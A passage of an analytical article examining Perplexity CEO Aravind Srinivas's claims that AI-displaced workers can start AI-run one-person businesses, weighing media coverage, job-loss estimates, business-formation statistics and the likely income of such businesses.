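| Both, after the cut | 40% | 40% |

The first candidate has to learn AI to get back to where both started. That is a good reason for one person to follow Srinivas's advice, but the other candidate loses whatever that person gains, and the gain disappears if both follow it.

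The advice could help everyone if juniors who use AI well are productive enough for employers to want more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide a little support for this. They found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and flat or rising employment where people use it to complement their own work. But the finding is about occupations rather than individual habits, and the statistically clear gains are among workers over 40.

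### Skills that outlast the tools

Srinivas's first premise complicates his conclusion. If tools change every three to six months, they will go through two to eight generations in the year or two a young person spends getting good at something, so that person should not specialize in a single product.

He gave Mogilko a good example of a skill that became obsolete. "Googling was actually a skill" when he was growing up, he said, because people had to know which phrases and date limits would find a page. He still used those tricks to find very old links, and thought Perplexity could teach its AI to use them too. Prompting may well go the same way, because needing clever instructions is a flaw that a product's maker wants to fix.

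Knowing a subject well enough to judge AI output should stay useful for longer. Comet's failures on spreadsheets are a problem for a user who can't spot a wrong entry, whichever model produced it. This is why Srinivas's advice to Mogilko is better than his advice to Berman, and why using AI more can sometimes be worse. In October 2025, Fortune reported that he told a student who was using Comet to cheat, "Absolutely don't do this". That student was using AI more, but probably wasn't learning much about the subject.

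The payroll study suggests that practical experience matters too. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring, even after the researchers adjusted for education. A chatbot can explain how to handle a difficult client, but most people learn it by watching a colleague do it. Starting as an intern, as Srinivas suggests, would help people learn this way, provided companies keep taking interns.

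## The claim that displaced workers can start their own businesses

In July 2025 Srinivas said that people who lost their jobs would either start companies with the help of AI or learn to use it and join new ones. He returned to the idea of starting companies in March 2026, in the All-In interview with Jason Calacanis, and it drew far more criticism than his recruiting forecast or his advice about scrolling.

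### What he said on All-In

Calacanis recorded the interview at Nvidia's GTC conference and released it on 23 March 2026. When he asked what the next six months would bring, Srinivas said Perplexity wanted to help businesses "run as autonomously as possible". Srinivas also brought up the one-person, billion-dollar company that people in AI like to predict. He said some people say it already exists because companies pay individual researchers about a billion dollars, but he didn't think those payments created new value.

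Srinivas was more interested in people who "would otherwise drive Ubers". In the machine transcript published by StationLM, he imagined them buying a Mac mini and setting up Perplexity's Personal Computer on it. The software would run their advertising on Instagram and Google, charge customers through Stripe, ship new features and handle customer support. The owner would make "hundreds of thousands or even millions a year" and could be "sipping wine in Napa". He then qualified all of this by saying that everybody thinks AI can already do it, but that it's "not there yet".

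Calacanis pointed out that a tool which lets one person reach a million in revenue also removes the need to hire anyone. He was 70% to 80% positive about this, he said, and a little worried the rest of the time. Srinivas's answer runs roughly like this:

1. America has always been about entrepreneurship and exploring new things.
2. Henry Ford's factories brought jobs, but "put people into a box".
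3. Most people don't enjoy their jobs.
4. They can now learn to use AI tools and start a "mini business".
5. If the business pays for their needs for a year or more, and gives them a good life and a feeling of ownership, that "glorious future" is worth some temporary displacement.

The fifth step depends on a major condition, and Srinivas didn't estimate how many people would meet it or say what would happen to those who didn't. Calacanis added that people would have to be resilient, resourceful and "rugged individualists", and Srinivas agreed.

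Most readers never saw the condition. Rogelberg (2026), in *Perplexity CEO says AI layoffs aren’t so bad*, the Fortune story that spread the remarks, quotes Srinivas on starting a mini business and then on temporary displacement, with an ellipsis in place of the condition. Her headline adds that people "hate their jobs anyways". "Hate" was Calacanis's word, but Srinivas replied "Exactly" when Calacanis cut in with "No, they hate them", so the headline is harsh but not invented. A Newsweek story, which the Miami Herald carried as *CEO Says ‘Glorious Future' of AI is Worth Workers Losing Jobs*, prints the condition almost in full. Neither story mentions Srinivas's admission that AI can't yet run a business.

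Srinivas's full remarks are more reasonable than the clipped version, but the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones whose businesses do well.

### The backlash and the case for him

NDTV's *As Oracle Layoffs Dominate Headlines* noted that the remarks spread while Oracle was reportedly cutting more than 20,000 jobs. Business Today's *‘If there is temporary job displacement…’* (2026) collected replies from X. One person wrote that people with terrible diseases need their jobs for the health insurance. Another said that a man worth millions had told a single mother to be grateful for losing her job, because she could now start a business using his product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Faces Backlash Over ‘Glorious Future’ Remark on AI Job Losses* points out that many workers lack the savings, capital or skills to become entrepreneurs.

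The sharpest objection came from a Reddit user quoted in the Miami Herald, who argued that if people dislike working and turn up anyway, the job must be very valuable to them, so taking it away doesn't help them. The user compared this to removing someone's crutches because they chafe. This seems right, and it means Srinivas's third step counts against his conclusion, because the more people dislike their jobs, the more they must need the pay.

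Srinivas also had defenders. One X user said he was "kinda right", because a few years ago one person couldn't realistically run operations, marketing, support and product alone. OpenAI, which sells such tools, makes a more careful and much more modest case. It says generative AI makes it easier for founders to get a rough version of many skills they lack, so more people can test an idea before committing much money. It concedes that AI can't remove the risks, and that founders with partners, contacts or capital start ahead. It expects a larger number of modest businesses, but perhaps no wave of fast-growing ones.

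The other argument for starting a business is that it gives people control over their work. Success reports a survey by Gusto, a payroll company, in which 54% of solo founders said they wanted to be their own boss and 53% wanted flexible hours. So Srinivas is describing something people want. But these founders had chosen to work alone, and someone who has just lost a job may care more about a steady income.

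### Ford, Microsoft and jobs people don't enjoy

Whether most people dislike their jobs depends on how the question is asked. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of American workers, 51% were extremely or very satisfied with their job overall, 37% were somewhat satisfied, and 12% were dissatisfied. Gallup instead measures "engagement", roughly how enthusiastic people are about their work and how involved they are in it, and classed about 31% of American employees as engaged in 2024. A person can be bored most days and still be fairly satisfied with the job as a whole, including its pay and colleagues. Srinivas's claim that most people "don't enjoy" their jobs is defensible on Gallup's measure, but Pew's results contradict Calacanis's claim that they "hate" them.

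Srinivas's historical argument is weaker. Ford didn't invent the factory, which had existed in America for about a century when he introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. His workers did hate the work, and annual turnover that year was around 370%. In January 1914 Ford responded by roughly doubling pay to $5 a day, and men queued for the jobs. This supports Srinivas's view that such work was unpleasant, but also his critics' view that people did it for the pay.

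In July 2026 he made a similar argument about offices, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that Microsoft had created the office worker to sell more software, according to Antipov's report of the interview. But white-collar workers already outnumbered blue-collar workers in the United States by 1956, nineteen years before Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had published *White Collar*, a book about the alienation of office employees, in 1951. A milder version of the claim is true, since Word, Excel and PowerPoint shaped what office workers do all day, and Microsoft profited from each licence it sold.

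In both stories, a company made up employment fairly recently, so losing it sounds like a return to normal. Even if the history were right, it would have little bearing on how people pay their rent now. Perplexity would also like to sell an agent to every owner of a mini business, so a future critic could make the same claim about Srinivas and mini businesses.

### How temporary the displacement would be

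Srinivas called the displacement temporary, but the evidence from earlier technologies is discouraging. According to the Miami Herald, Goldman Sachs researchers found that people who lost jobs to new technology stayed unemployed longer and suffered more financially than people who lost them for other reasons. They estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of workers over the next decade, and that a recession would make it worse. Long unemployment also makes it harder to start a business, because it uses up the savings that the business would need.

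It is less clear that AI has displaced many people so far. Rogelberg cites a count by the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, of more than 101,000 AI-linked job losses in the United States since February 2025. She also quotes Oxford Economics, which told clients that firms "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale" and accused companies of "AI washing", or blaming the technology for cuts they would have made anyway. Chief executives who over-hired have a reason to blame AI, so counts based on company announcements are probably too high. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI contributed to as many as 10,000 net job losses a month in certain sectors in 2025. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

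In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. The gap came from people whom employers never hired, so layoffs may be the wrong thing to count. The researchers named AI as a possible cause but did not establish that it was the main one. The payroll data on young workers show a similar pattern.

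This complicates the arguments of both Srinivas and his critics, which were about an office worker who dislikes a job and loses it. A laid-off manager could use severance pay, former clients and knowledge of the industry to set up as a consultant. A graduate whom nobody hired has no job to escape, no severance pay, no former clients and little knowledge of how an industry works. AI can supply some of that knowledge but not the clients.

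### More businesses, fewer employees

A Perplexity spokesperson defended the company's chief executive by telling the New York Post that Americans had filed 16 million business applications since it launched in December 2022, "contributing to the reversal of a 40-year decline". The number is plausible, but the rise began before Perplexity had a product. The total works out at about 5 million applications a year, and the Census Bureau had already counted about 5.4 million in 2021. Bank of America Institute's *Small Business Checkpoint* (2023) dates the surge to the pandemic and found that it was continuing in July 2023, when applications likely to lead to a business with a payroll were 40% above their 2019 average.

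An application also doesn't always lead to a business. The Census Bureau counts requests for an employer identification number, a tax number that people can obtain and never use. Within the total, it tracks two narrower groups. "High-propensity" applications have features, such as coming from a corporation, that make a payroll statistically likely. Applications with "planned wages" include a date on which the applicant expects to start paying staff.

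Rogelberg confuses these measures. She describes high-propensity applications as those likely to hire and reports that they rose by more than 15%, but then treats the rise as a sign that new companies don't plan to hire. Her numbers are correct. Bank of America's *小企业检查点*, a repost on a Chinese research site of the bank's March 2026 report, gives a 15.1% rise in high-propensity applications in the year to January, and a 4.4% fall in those with planned wages. The sensible reading is that more people are setting up firms that look likely to hire, but fewer say they will.

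That gap persisted. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *A new generation of business formation*, found it widest in the information sector, where AI tools are probably most useful. They also found that applications from Gen Z were growing more than twice as fast as those from older generations. The Gen Z applicants may have seen an opportunity, or they may have been unable to find a job, and application counts don't show which.

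AI doesn't explain all of the shrinkage. J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that average employment at companies less than a year old has fallen steadily for 20 years, from between seven and nine people to three or four, partly because outside contractors have become easier to hire.

The most direct evidence on whether AI leads people to start businesses comes from Gusto, which surveyed 1,051 founders for *2026 New Business Formation* (2026). Sixty per cent had used AI to help launch their business in 2025, and half of all founders surveyed said it made the process significantly faster or cheaper. Only 3% said they probably wouldn't have started without it. Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) estimates that about 174,000 of the more than 5 million businesses launched in 2025 very likely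 wouldn't exist without AI.

Even if a different would-be office worker had started each of these businesses, they would make up for only about 12% of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, the problem Srinivas wants them to solve. The comparison is rough because the shortfall built up over several years, while the businesses all date from one. Gusto also surveyed only people who had succeeded in launching a business, so its results leave out those who tried and gave up.

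Rogelberg's example of the new kind of company is TurboAI, a study tool that turns notes into flashcards and quizzes. Rudy Arora and Sarthak Dhawan started it in 2024, while at college, with less than $300. She reports that it has "8.5 billion users", more than the world's population and almost certainly a mistake for 8.5 million. Kene-Okafor (2025), in *20-year-old dropouts built AI notetaker Turbo AI to 5 million users*, a TechCrunch story from 23 October, reported that it was gaining 20,000 users a day. Growing at that rate from 5 million, it would have reached 8 million by 22 March 2026, when Fortune first ran the founders' story in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses*.

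TurboAI is still impressive on the corrected figures, with $1 million a month in revenue and 13 employees. But it is a poor example of what a displaced worker could do, because Dhawan had already founded Umax, an AI self-improvement app with over 20 million users and $6 million in yearly revenue, according to Product Hunt's *Sarthak Dhawan*. In July 2025 Srinivas had also suggested that displaced workers could join new companies. Arora told Fortune that TurboAI would have needed more than 100 employees without AI, so by his estimate it has about 90 fewer jobs for them.

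Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders* raises the argument that more small firms could make up for smaller teams. It found that start-up teams were about 10% smaller on average in tech hubs such as New York, Seattle and Austin. At that size, keeping total employment level would take about 11% more start-ups, which is plausible. At TurboAI's ratio, it would take nearly eight times as many.

### Whether a mini business would replace a wage

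The Peak reports data from Stripe, the payments company, showing that the number of people earning more than $1 million a year from a business they run alone more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. It is hard to say how much this should encourage anyone else without knowing the starting number.

The average US business without employees, by contrast, took in about $57,000 in 2022, before any costs. That average comes from Census figures reported by Moneywise, which show 29.8 million such businesses taking in a total of about $1.7 trillion. On All-In, Calacanis said he would have paid a researcher $70,000 to $80,000 a year for work that AI now does for him. Suppose that researcher earns $75,000, loses the job, and starts an average one-person business using Perplexity.

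| | Lost job | Business with Perplexity Pro | Business with Perplexity Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or receipts | $75,000 | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| Subscription for a year, paid monthly | none | $240 | $2,400 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | $5,740 | $8,020 | $7,710 |
| Left before income tax and other costs | $69,260 | $48,740 | $46,890 |

The researcher is more than $20,000 a year worse off, and the real gap is probably wider because the table leaves out equipment, advertising, extra AI credits and health insurance, which many American employers help pay for. Taxes are higher because self-employed people pay the employer's share as well as their own. To match the old wage while paying for a Pro subscription, the business would need receipts of about $81,000, roughly 40% above the mean, and no other costs.

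The average is only a rough guide. Many of the 29.8 million are side jobs that bring in a few thousand dollars, so someone working full-time should expect to do better than the average suggests, but a few very large earners also raise it. The figures also predate ChatGPT's wide use, and prices have risen since. The example still shows that software is a minor expense for most people. Even if the subscription were free, the researcher would be about $20,000 short, because the business needs more customers.

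A displaced worker's new business also has to last. About a fifth of new American business establishments close within a year and about half within five, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those figures cover only establishments with employees. A one-person firm costs less to keep going through a slow period but is also much easier to abandon, so its odds of survival could be better or worse. Many closures are not disasters, since some owners take a job instead, but that option is less dependable for people who started a business because jobs had disappeared.

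Srinivas was less optimistic about starting an AI company. In September 2025, Marina Mogilko asked him whether people still had an opportunity to build something in AI. "Realistically, it's gotten much harder," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He warned that the big companies would go after anything that worked, and advised founders to pick a subject they were obsessed with, since they couldn't predict what competitors would do.

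Srinivas was talking about ideas that reach $100 million in revenue or more, and no AI lab will compete with a business as small as a dog groomer. But the business he described on All-In ships new features and charges for them through Stripe, which makes it a software company. If an agent can build and run that product for one former Uber driver, it can build a competing one for another, and the price will fall until neither driver makes hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Businesses that depend on a local reputation or a manual skill are safer from this kind of competition, though AI also does less of their work.

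The cost of the tools could matter more for owners who want AI to run the business autonomously. In June 2026 Srinivas said some users were spending more than $10,000 a month on Perplexity Computer. That is at least $120,000 a year, twice what the average one-person business takes in. They are presumably companies or very heavy users, and a bookkeeper who wants help with invoices would spend a tiny fraction of that. But an owner who had Computer handle advertising, billing, support and product development all day, as Srinivas imagined, might spend much closer to $10,000 a month.
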